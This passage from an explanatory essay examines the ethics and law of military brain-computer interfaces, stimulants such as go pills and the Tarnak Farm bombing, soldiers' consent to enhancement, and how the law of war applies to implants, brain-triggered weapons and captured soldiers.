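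Researchers could test Enemark's fear before anyone builds the full system. They could give pilots in a simulator the same advice on a screen, by voice and through a simple brain-computer interface, include some wrong advice, and count how often the pilots rejected it each way. Fewer rejections through the interface would support his fear. Designers could also make every message from the AI feel different from anything the brain produces by itself, for example by sending it as a colour or a buzz.

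A philosopher and a neurosurgeon argue in Freethink that any device that controls a user's movements must let the user override it. That is a good minimum, but an override protects a pilot only if she can still tell that she disagrees with the device. Until a test shows that she can, the cautious course is to build interfaces that only read from the brain. This gives up little, because reading is the part that works, and the pilot can still receive information through her eyes and ears.

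### Which of them leads

Supporters of human-machine teams often compare the teams to centaurs, with a human head on a strong animal's body. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke (2023) think the teams are more likely to resemble the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a human body, because the AI would work out what to do and the humans would do it. Enemark takes up the comparison and thinks a pilot connected to an AI might become its follower.

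This could happen without any interface. A pilot with a few seconds to choose from a list of targets is already following whoever made the list. It may also happen for good military reasons. If software becomes better at air combat than people, pilots who overrule it will lose more fights, and commanders will start ordering them to follow its plan. Experiments in which humans and AI together did worse than the AI alone support this reasoning, at least for decisions with a correct answer.

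Jolivet expects brain interfaces to matter little for most aerial drones, since small attack drones will probably rely on their own software and large, slow ones can keep ordinary controls. He makes an exception for drones that accompany a jet. He expects the interfaces to have a larger role on the ground, where a person might use one to control a humanoid robot in a ruined town full of fighters and civilians. Speed matters less there, and his main reason for using a human is that people understand such places better than software does.

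That arrangement is a centaur, because the human makes the judgments and the robot is exposed to the danger. It is also the use where the interface's speed matters least, and a soldier with good goggles and a hand controller might do the job nearly as well. His argument that an interface would make the soldier feel present in the scene is plausible but untested, and the robot would still need a radio link that an enemy could jam.

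## What soldiers may be asked to accept: drugs, implants and experiments

Armies have long used drugs to keep soldiers awake, and a minder who watches drones through the night is an obvious candidate for them. Cognitive enhancement includes drugs, brain stimulation and devices that improve a healthy person's alertness, memory or thinking. No army is known to give healthy soldiers brain implants, so most of the evidence about enhancement on duty comes from pills.

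### Go pills

British and German pilots took amphetamines in the Second World War and American pilots took them in Vietnam, according to the Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center's *Performance Maintenance During Continuous Flight Operations* (2000), a guide for US Navy doctors. Aircrews call the stimulant a "go pill" and the sedative that helps them sleep afterwards a "no-go pill". The US Department of Defense's *Use of Stimulant/Sedative Medications* (1996) dates the Air Force's use of stimulants to 1960 for bomber crews and 1962 for fighter crews. It states that no one had reported any problems with them, but also that nobody had formally gathered data. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that the pills were safe.

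After the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force surveyed its fighter pilots anonymously. Of the 464 who replied, 65% had used go pills during the deployment. Only 43% of the pilots replied, so the true share could have been anywhere from 28% to 85%. Some commanders, worried about addiction, told their pilots to stop, and the Air Force banned the pills that year. It brought them back in 1996 for long missions over the Balkans and later added modafinil, a newer narcolepsy drug that doctors generally consider less addictive. Rocky Jedick, a flight doctor, lists both drugs as approved for certain aircrew in particular situations.

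The Navy guide describes its aim as "performance maintenance", meaning a pill should keep a tired pilot at her usual standard and not raise her above it. It recommends sleep first, including naps of ten minutes or more, and allows stimulants only in combat or exceptional circumstances, with the squadron commander's authorisation.

Fatigue impairs vigilance first, then judgement, and well-practised skills last, according to the guide. This is a problem for minders, whose job consists almost entirely of vigilance and judgement. In one Army study, three helicopter crews flew a simulator for 14 hours a day and slept four hours a night. They made errors of judgement but could still fly on the fifth day, although doctors had thought them unsafe after the third night. According to the guide, the worst lapses are likely to come from a tired pilot on an uneventful patrol between three and six in the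 morning. A minder on a quiet night shift would be in much the same position.

### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, two American F-16 pilots, Harry Schmidt and William Umbach, were flying home from a long patrol over Afghanistan when they saw flashes near Kandahar. The flashes came from Canadian soldiers practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda camp. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force May Have a Bitter Pill to Swallow*, Schmidt asked to fire his cannon and was told to hold fire and stand by. He flew lower, saw more flashes, said he was acting in self-defence and dropped a 500-pound bomb, which killed four soldiers and wounded eight. A moment later, a ground commander warned that friendly troops were at Kandahar.

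Both pilots had taken a go pill during the flight. Schmidt's lawyer, Charles Gittins, planned to argue that repeated doses had impaired the pilots' judgement, but admitted that he did not know whether they had and that the drugs were not at the heart of his case. His main argument was that nobody had told the pilots about the exercise, though people often remember the case as one in which they blamed the drug. The Pentagon's investigation ruled out stimulants as a factor. Canada's Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002) agreed that the pilots did not know of the exercise but still placed the proximate fault on them. Its published summary does not mention drugs.

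In *Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military* (2008), the philosopher Wolfendale distinguishes excuses from exemptions. An excuse, such as ignorance or a threat, removes the blame for one act by someone who could reason normally. An exemption applies when a person's ability to understand reasons or control herself has broken down, for example through illness or a drug.

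Schmidt did not know about the exercise, which was a fairly good excuse until the controllers told him to wait. If he had waited, he could have learned the truth. He would still have an excuse if he reasonably believed that he was about to be shot down, and three Air Force combat pilots who reviewed the case thought he had acted reasonably. The Canadian board noted that the weapons on the ground could not reach the aircraft at the height they had been flying. If the aircraft had been a drone, there would have been no pilot to defend. Arkin argues for robots on this basis, because they can take the risk of waiting.

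There is little evidence that the drug would provide an exemption. The doses were 5 to 10 milligrams, and a former head of fatigue research at a NASA centre compared the effect to that of coffee, though he said it would also depend on how much the pilots had taken in the preceding weeks. A fair comparison is also between a pilot on a go pill and the same pilot without one, late at night after a long patrol, rather than a rested pilot. The Air Force said that fatigue had contributed to nearly 100 mishaps and stimulants to none. But it hands out the pills itself, and fatigue is much easier to blame than a small dose of a drug.

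If the drug had impaired Schmidt, some of the blame would shift to the Air Force doctors who prescribed the pills and the commanders who scheduled his missions. Wolfendale would therefore not simply treat him like a drunk driver, who is responsible for having chosen to drink. The commanders might share the blame even without the drug if they had sent out pilots too tired to judge what they saw.

The Air Force charged both men with manslaughter and assault, which carried up to 64 years in prison, and then dropped those charges. Umbach accepted a reprimand and retired. Schmidt at first demanded a court-martial, then agreed to let a general decide the case. According to The Washington Times (2004), the general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, fined him $5,672 and wrote that he had "flagrantly disregarded a direct order". Gittins denied that the controllers had given such an order. Neither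 man faced a court-martial, so the argument about the pills was never considered at a military trial.

### Whether a soldier can say no

The Air Force said that its pilots took go pills voluntarily. Wolfendale doubts that service members can choose freely, because their superiors control promotion and dismissal, and they learn to obey and to fit in. American soldiers must also accept medical treatment that the military considers necessary to keep them fit for combat. During the Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration let the Pentagon waive consent for two drugs still officially under investigation, one against nerve gas and one against botulism. Wolfendale writes that both were compulsory for all troops going to Iraq.

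Soldiers who volunteer for experiments have more protection. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022) describes American rules that keep superior officers out of recruitment, let subjects leave at any time and require an independent monitor. Britain appoints an independent medical officer, and in both countries an ethics committee must approve the research. But these rules cover only research, so a soldier may find it easier to refuse an experimental headset than the finished product.

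Moreno and his co-authors reject the idea that soldiers are as vulnerable as prisoners or children. They think soldiers can weigh risks if researchers tell them enough, but that researchers usually don't. A patient who joins a trial weighs the medical risk against the hope of a cure, while a healthy soldier who tests an enhancement weighs it against a military benefit that the consent form may barely describe. One US Army form from 2019, for a trial of anti-fatigue drugs, described the benefit only as a contribution to medical knowledge and to research on possible military uses.

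They would require researchers to show that an enhancement is militarily necessary, meaning nothing cheaper or safer does the same job. They therefore criticise RAND's game, whose players never compared the imaginary brain interfaces with existing equipment. Worn devices that speed up training or language learning might meet this requirement, but an implant that saves a healthy drone pilot half a second probably would not. *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013) lists necessity among nine conditions for enhancing soldiers, along with consent, the soldier's dignity and the accountability of superiors.

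Moreno and colleagues also argue that enhancements benefit soldiers as a group, much as vaccination protects people through herd immunity, because a winning army loses fewer soldiers. The comparison is shaky because an enemy can adopt the same headset, and then both armies would bear the medical risk without either gaining an advantage.

When a device's software learns, nobody can list all its risks in advance. Consent given in January may not cover what the device does to its wearer by June. If it doesn't, researchers should ask for consent again, just as engineers must retest a weapon that learns.

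### After the service ends

Unlike go pills, which wear off within hours, an implant stays in the brain. Moreno and colleagues cite estimates of surgical complications in 20–40% of cases and hardware complications in 24–50%. Because the sensors wear out, a pilot who needed a working implant for ten years might need two to five, each requiring its own operation. Moreno and colleagues do not think the danger alone rules out implants, since soldiers accept other dangers, but they want evidence of military necessity before anyone weighs the surgical risk.

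Even a worn brain interface might affect its user's personality or memory, or leave him dependent on it. The best evidence of such effects comes from patients with implants. Some Parkinson's patients treated with deep brain stimulation have felt alienated from themselves. But some scholars argue that a device that makes a patient less impulsive could give him more control over his life.

Penn CERL's *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers* (2023), the report of an American conference, lists "disenhancement" and lifelong care among the questions to settle. If an army removes an implant when a soldier leaves, she has another operation and loses an ability she may rely on. If she keeps it, someone must maintain it and protect it from hackers for decades, perhaps after the manufacturer has closed. The fairest arrangement would let her choose, make the army pay either way, and put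 both promises in writing before the first operation.

She would also leave behind recordings of her brain activity. Moreno and colleagues point out that military patients have limited rights over their medical data, and that other agencies, scientists, drug companies and allied governments might want access. They recommend that researchers tell volunteers what the device records, who can see it and how well it is protected. They do not say who should own the recordings.

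Who owns these recordings may matter less than how an army can use them. Suppose a minder approves a strike that kills a child, and the recording shows that something caught her attention half a second earlier. A prosecutor could present this as proof that she saw the child, although the signal shows only that she noticed something. The recording could also help her, for instance by proving that she was exhausted and the system should have taken her off duty. A commander might use the same data to identify the minders who hesitate most and replace them. An army could reduce these dangers by using the signals only to detect fatigue during a shift and then deleting them. The exception would be recordings made around a disputed attack, which the minder and her lawyer should be able to see.

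### Dulling fear and guilt

Some drugs might change how a minder feels about killing. Wolfendale's main example is propranolol, a heart drug that researchers have tested for preventing traumatic memories. In one study, people who took it before hearing an upsetting story later remembered the details but showed little emotion about them. In another, people who took it paid less attention to bad outcomes in a gambling task.

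Wolfendale argues that emotions help people notice what matters morally, so a soldier who takes such a drug may miss reasons not to shoot. She accepts that he might still behave well, but if the drug were strong enough, his conduct would no longer depend on his own judgement. Armies expect soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders, so soldiers must be able to recognise them. She concludes that armies must not use any technology that undermines moral responsibility, even if it improves performance.

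That rule does not count against every drug. Exhaustion also makes people worse at weighing reasons, so a small dose of a stimulant might leave a tired minder more responsible for her decisions. The studies of propranolol did not involve soldiers or decisions to kill, so they show a possible danger but not how large it is.

Drugs that reduce fear also need to be considered separately from drugs that reduce guilt. A drug that calmed a frightened soldier might save lives, if he still noticed when someone tried to surrender. A minder at a distant console is in little danger, so she has much less to gain from it. Guilt, or the expectation of it, is part of why she would let a crying man go. A minder without it might still catch errors and apply the law, but she would be much less likely to spare a lawful target. Researchers could test this by giving some minders a guilt-reducing drug and others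 a placebo, then counting how often each group held fire in simulated attacks.

Wolfendale also thinks dulling guilt harms the soldier. She borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a truck driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel something a bystander would not, and would find him cold if he didn't. She quotes a bomber pilot from the Vietnam War who was ashamed of feeling nothing. After Tarnak Farm, the general who punished Schmidt rebuked him for showing no heartfelt remorse. In Chicago magazine's *Harry Schmidt's War*, the victims' families also deplore his lack of remorse.

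This is a weak reason to deny treatment to a soldier made ill by guilt, and Wolfendale accepts that guilt can become an obsession. A drug given after a mission cannot change how the soldier behaved on it. But a minder who works every night would be treated before the next night's attacks, so doctors would have to take her off duty while the drug could still affect her.

### The case for saying yes

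Supporters of enhancement reply that a state which sends people to war owes them whatever helps them to survive. Chatham House contrasts war with sport, where drugs may be cheating, because a soldier's performance can decide whether she, the people around her and the people she is defending live. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Soldier Enhancement Ethical Risks and Opportunities* adds that a military advantage, such as staying alert for longer, can sometimes be an ethical advantage too.

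The argument is strong for a minder, because her mistakes harm other people. Suppose a tired reviewer would catch 30 of the 100 wrong targets on a list, and a well-tested pill would raise that to 50. If she refuses the pill and reviews the list anyway, the army carries out 20 more wrong attacks. Her right to control her own body doesn't give her a right to do the job badly. But that doesn't mean her commander may force her to take the pill, because he can give the list to someone who has slept. The case for ordering her to take it becomes serious only if there is no such person and the attack cannot wait.

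*The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) argues that reducing the risk to soldiers through technology can make governments more likely to use force, and that enhancing soldiers may change the military's relationship with the society it defends.

Saving lives is also a weaker justification for an enhancement that is harder to undo. A commander may reasonably ground a pilot who is too tired to fly and refuses a pill, since she can fly again after a night's sleep. If he grounds every pilot who refuses a brain implant, surgery becomes a condition of the job, even if the consent form describes it as voluntary.

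## How the law of war applies to brain technologies

No treaty on the law of war deals specifically with brain implants, so lawyers have to apply rules that states wrote for rifles, gas and prison camps. It is fairly clear how these rules apply to implants that pass on a soldier's orders, but harder to say how they apply to a gun that fires before its operator is aware of what she has seen.

### Whether an implant needs a weapons review

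Suppose an air force wants to give its pilots an implant that commands an armed drone. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would ever forbid its use. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner (2016), in *Soldier 2.0*, define a weapon as something that can injure people or damage objects in combat. "Means of warfare" is a wider term that includes the equipment an army uses to deliver force. On these definitions, an artificial arm that fires bullets is a weapon, and the drone pilot's implant is a means of warfare. A go pill is neither, because it does not injure the enemy. They do not count the soldier as a weapon, since technology has not yet turned people into objects.

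In *Cognitively Enhanced Humans as Both Warfighters and Weapons of War*, Sharp argues instead that a soldier can be part of a weapon while keeping the status and duties of a soldier. She imagines a chip that learns as a brain does and works out ideas with its wearer. The pair might, for example, write persuasive stories online, each tailored to particular enemy soldiers. Neither could do this alone, so Sharp calls the pair a weapon. Reviewers would have to assess the two together, and she thinks it uncertain whether the pair would pass. The chip might sometimes overrule the person, but she argues that it could follow the law of war without human control.

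Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, argues that a pilot with an implant is not a weapon, because the pilot can stop at any time. Koecke still counts the pilot as part of a weapon system, because an enemy who captures a rifle can fire it, while an enemy who captures the pilot cannot fire the pilot's drone. This is not convincing, because a rifle with a fingerprint lock also works only for its owner, and nobody would call the owner part of the gun.

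Whether reviewers call the pilot a weapon matters less than what they test. If they examine the drone and the implant separately, they may miss mistakes that occur only when a tired pilot uses both. They can test the drone, the implant and the pilot together without calling her a weapon. None of these lawyers concludes that a pilot with an implant loses a soldier's legal protection, and it would be dangerous to do so.

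States could still leave the implant out of a review because they define "means" differently. Moulin writes in *No More Humans?* that the American definition is broad enough to include personnel, while Britain treats "means" and "weapons" as the same thing. Britain could therefore review the drone but not the implant. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) write in *Cyborg Soldiers* that a device that monitors a soldier only for medical care needs no weapons review, but may need one if it can also stimulate her brain to change how she fights.

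A review might also have to consider injuries to the pilot. Hohenlohe, in a book on the Austrian defence ministry's website, notes that the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering does not distinguish a state's own soldiers from the enemy's. The rule mainly protects enemies, so applying it to the pilot would be unusual, but reviewers would then have to examine the surgery as well as the drone.

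Sharp also argues that states could use force in self-defence to stop a rival from building her imagined weapon, because they could not defend themselves once it existed. This goes much too far, since it would let a state bomb a laboratory over a chip that may never work. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and even governments that accept striking first usually require an imminent attack.

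### Who decided to fire

Koecke compares two ways of firing a machine gun mounted on a remote-controlled vehicle. In the first, the soldier imagines pressing a button, and the interface passes on the command. In the second, she watches a rapid series of pictures, as in DARPA's warning system for soldiers on watch, and the gun fires as soon as her brain responds to a target, before she is aware of it. She can switch the system off but cannot stop a particular shot.

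In an example that Koecke borrows, a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon, killing a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier who has to decide consciously whether to shoot can check where the man is aiming, but a brain-triggered gun may already have shot him.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to do the act, and must either mean to cause the result or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Both requirements are hard to prove in the goatherd's death. The soldier's brain produced the signal, but she did not choose to send it, so her lawyer could compare the shot to a movement during a seizure. She also had no time to judge whether the goatherd was a civilian, so it is hard to say that she meant to kill one.

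A prosecutor would probably concentrate on the moment when she switched the system on. Suppose tests had shown that one shot in 20 hits a civilian, and she expected to fire 100 shots. The chance of hitting no civilians would be

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

She could hardly claim that she didn't know civilians would die. If the error rate were one in 10,000, the chance of hitting any civilian in 100 shots would be about 1%, and the prosecutor would have to argue that she was reckless. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in a case about attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, but the Rome Statute generally requires more than recklessness.

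White examined this problem early on in *Brave New World* (2008) and, according to Mind Hacks' *Neuroweapons, war crimes and the preconscious brain* (2008), concluded that war of this kind needs a new legal framework. Blaming the soldier's commander does not fully solve the problem. Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but if the soldier committed no crime, her commander had none to prevent. A court would have to convict the commander for his own decision to use the gun. The state's responsibility is simpler because, as Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner explain, it does not usually depend on intent. The goatherd's family could therefore have a claim to compensation even if nobody went to prison.

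Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone could lawfully use such a gun. Noll argues that applying the law of war requires a single human being's thinking, tied to language, and that a brain signal alone does not provide this. Koecke replies that soldiers under fire do not debate with themselves in words either. She still finds the gun unlawful, because attackers must take every feasible precaution, and letting the same soldier decide consciously is an easy one. The soldier's unconscious choices could at best be as good as conscious ones, so speed is the only reason to prefer them.

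Koecke gives two answers to the argument from speed. If the law bans brain triggers for everyone, no side falls behind by giving them up, and an army cannot cite a pace of fighting it created as an excuse. If an enemy speeds up the fighting with autonomous weapons, which the law does not ban outright, an army could respond with automatic defences, so it would still not need a gun that fires before its operator can object. No court has considered such a weapon, but Koecke's reasoning on precautions is persuasive.

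Existing law is easier to apply when someone else takes control of the soldier's body. In 2013, researchers at the University of Washington sent signals between two people's brains so that one could move the other's hand from across the campus. If a hacker moved a soldier's trigger finger this way, the soldier could argue that the movement was involuntary, and the hacker could be guilty.

The Rome Statute also excuses a soldier if a drug has made her unable to understand or control what she is doing, unless she took it voluntarily and ignored the risk that she would commit a crime. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner doubt that taking a drug on duty is ever truly voluntary. They think courts are more likely to accept that a drug reduced a soldier's responsibility than that it removed it.

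### Chemicals and devices that attack the brain

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into the building and then stormed it. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the effects of the gas. Russian officials called it a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Nobody can control how much of a gas each person in a theatre breathes, so a dose that puts one hostage to sleep may stop another's breathing. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Russia's decision to use the gas but found that poor planning and inadequate medical care had violated the hostages' right to life.

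The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the use in war of gases that put soldiers to sleep, because it defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. The treaty makes an exception for law enforcement, and governments disagreed about whether this allowed police to use gases that act on the brain. In December 2021, the member states adopted the understanding that using such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, with Russia opposed and 33 states abstaining.

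The decision interprets the treaty but does not amend it, so a government that voted no may keep following its own reading. It also covers only aerosols, not drugged darts, for example. For armies, the decision matters mainly because it makes it harder for a government to avoid the ban by calling an assault a police operation.

A drug that changes what people want is a harder case. Suppose an army sprayed a hormone that made enemy soldiers trust strangers and lose interest in fighting. Its lawyers could claim that soldiers who can still walk, see and shoot are not incapacitated. The other side could reply that a soldier who has lost the will to fight is incapacitated in the way that matters most. The second reading fits the treaty's purpose better, but member states could remove the doubt with another decision like their 2021 one.

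The treaty does not cover devices that affect the brain by sound, magnetic fields or microwaves, because they do not act chemically. An army would have to judge them under general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. In 1995 states specifically banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. But that ban protects only "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses, so it probably would not protect a soldier with an artificial eye.

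Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner ask whether an army could lawfully overload a chip in an enemy soldier's head if this damaged her brain. She is a lawful target, so attacking her is not in itself unlawful. The attacker might argue that it was destroying equipment and that the brain damage was incidental, as burns can be when a shell hits a tank. This argument is weak if the weapon always damages the brain, because its designers can then hardly deny intending the damage. But Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner also think the injury might be lawful if no other method could remove the threat.

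This exception could become too wide if armies assumed that every implanted soldier was unstoppable. Shereshevsky expects some to argue that the law should apply differently to enhanced soldiers, and compares this to a British argument at the Hague conference of 1899. Sir John Ardagh defended expanding bullets partly by arguing that colonial enemies were harder to stop than Europeans. The next speaker, Arthur Raffalovich, replied that colonial enemies and Europeans were all men who deserved the same treatment. An army that wants to burn out implanted chips should at least have to show that jamming them would not work.

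### A prisoner with a working implant

Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine soldiers who capture an enemy with a brain interface and cannot tell whether it is still sending data or could launch a strike. Like Enemark's captured pilot, the prisoner is still protected, so the soldiers may not kill her just because of what her implant might do, but they may disarm her. The table gives the likely legal position on other measures they might try.

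| What the captors do | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take her headset and read the maps stored in it | Lawful | Captors may seize military equipment and documents |
| Jam the implant's signal without hurting her | Lawful | It disarms her, much as taking her rifle would |
| Jam it in a way they know will damage her brain | Unlawful | It is violence against a prisoner |
| Cut the implant out | Unlawful unless she needs the operation for her health | Captors may not use surgery to disarm a prisoner |
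| Read her brain's responses to their questions | Disputed, probably unlawful | She cannot refuse to answer |
| Stimulate her brain to make her talk | Unlawful | It is coercion and, if the suffering is severe, torture |

Jamming could also hurt people other than prisoners. In another of Lubell and Al-Khateeb's scenarios, disrupting the link between soldiers and their drones could cause permanent brain damage to anyone nearby who uses a brain interface. If civilian patients were among them, the jamming would be an attack, and the rules on distinction and proportionality would apply.

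Reading a prisoner's brain is the most difficult case, because gathering intelligence from prisoners is lawful. Interrogators may ask whatever they like, but a prisoner has to give only her name, rank, date of birth and service number. Interrogators might show her photographs of air bases while her own implant records which ones she recognises. They could argue that they have not hurt or threatened her, and that listening to prisoners' conversations is an old and accepted practice. But unlike a prisoner who suspects a hidden microphone and keeps quiet, she cannot stop her brain from responding to the photographs.

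The Third Geneva Convention forbids "any other form of coercion" as well as torture. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner think this would prohibit giving a prisoner oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding, to make her trust her captors, even if it caused no pain. Brain reading differs because it bypasses her will without changing it, but it would still make her right to refuse worthless, which is a good reason to treat it as coercion. Andrew (2025), in *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture*, calls for careful examination of how interrogators and prisons might use such devices. An explicit rule would help, because interrogators will be tempted to use a method that leaves no marks.

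Enhancement could also weaken protections that prisoners already have. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights included sleep deprivation among interrogation techniques that it found inhuman. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner suggest that a drug which let soldiers manage with less sleep might call that finding into question, at least for soldiers who had taken it. A captor who relied on the drug's effect would need to know that it was still working and how much sleep the prisoner still needed, so the safer rule is to let every prisoner sleep normally. If a prisoner needs regular treatment to prevent serious harm from her enhancement and the camp cannot provide it, her captors must move her to a hospital that can.

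### UNESCO and laws on brain data

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It mostly covers civilian life, including medicine, consumer products and the monitoring of employees. The recommendation is not binding, so it cannot stop an army from reading a prisoner's brain or reusing a soldier's brain recordings. A defence ministry could still choose to adopt its principles of consent and mental privacy.

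National laws do not fill the gap. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to brain data in 2024, but those laws mainly regulate companies. They might protect a soldier who buys her own headset, but not one whose army issues it to her. Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. A Chilean soldier might be able to rely on this against her own army, but it would not help her if another country captured her. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that military neurotechnology has received less attention than civilian neurotechnology.

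*Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025) reports that the United States and China are already field-testing brain interfaces, and calls for more debate about national and international rules. Lloyd and Lambert's legal commentary, *Neurotechnology & the law*, finds profound gaps and lists combatant status, command responsibility and criminal liability among the difficult questions. Combatant status looks the least difficult, since a soldier with an implant is still a soldier. Criminal liability for a shot that nobody consciously chose is a real gap, and preventing such shots would be easier than deciding afterwards whom to blame. States could agree that no weapon may fire on a brain signal unless its operator has had time to veto the shot. The expert group in Geneva could include this rule in the instrument it is drafting on autonomous weapons.
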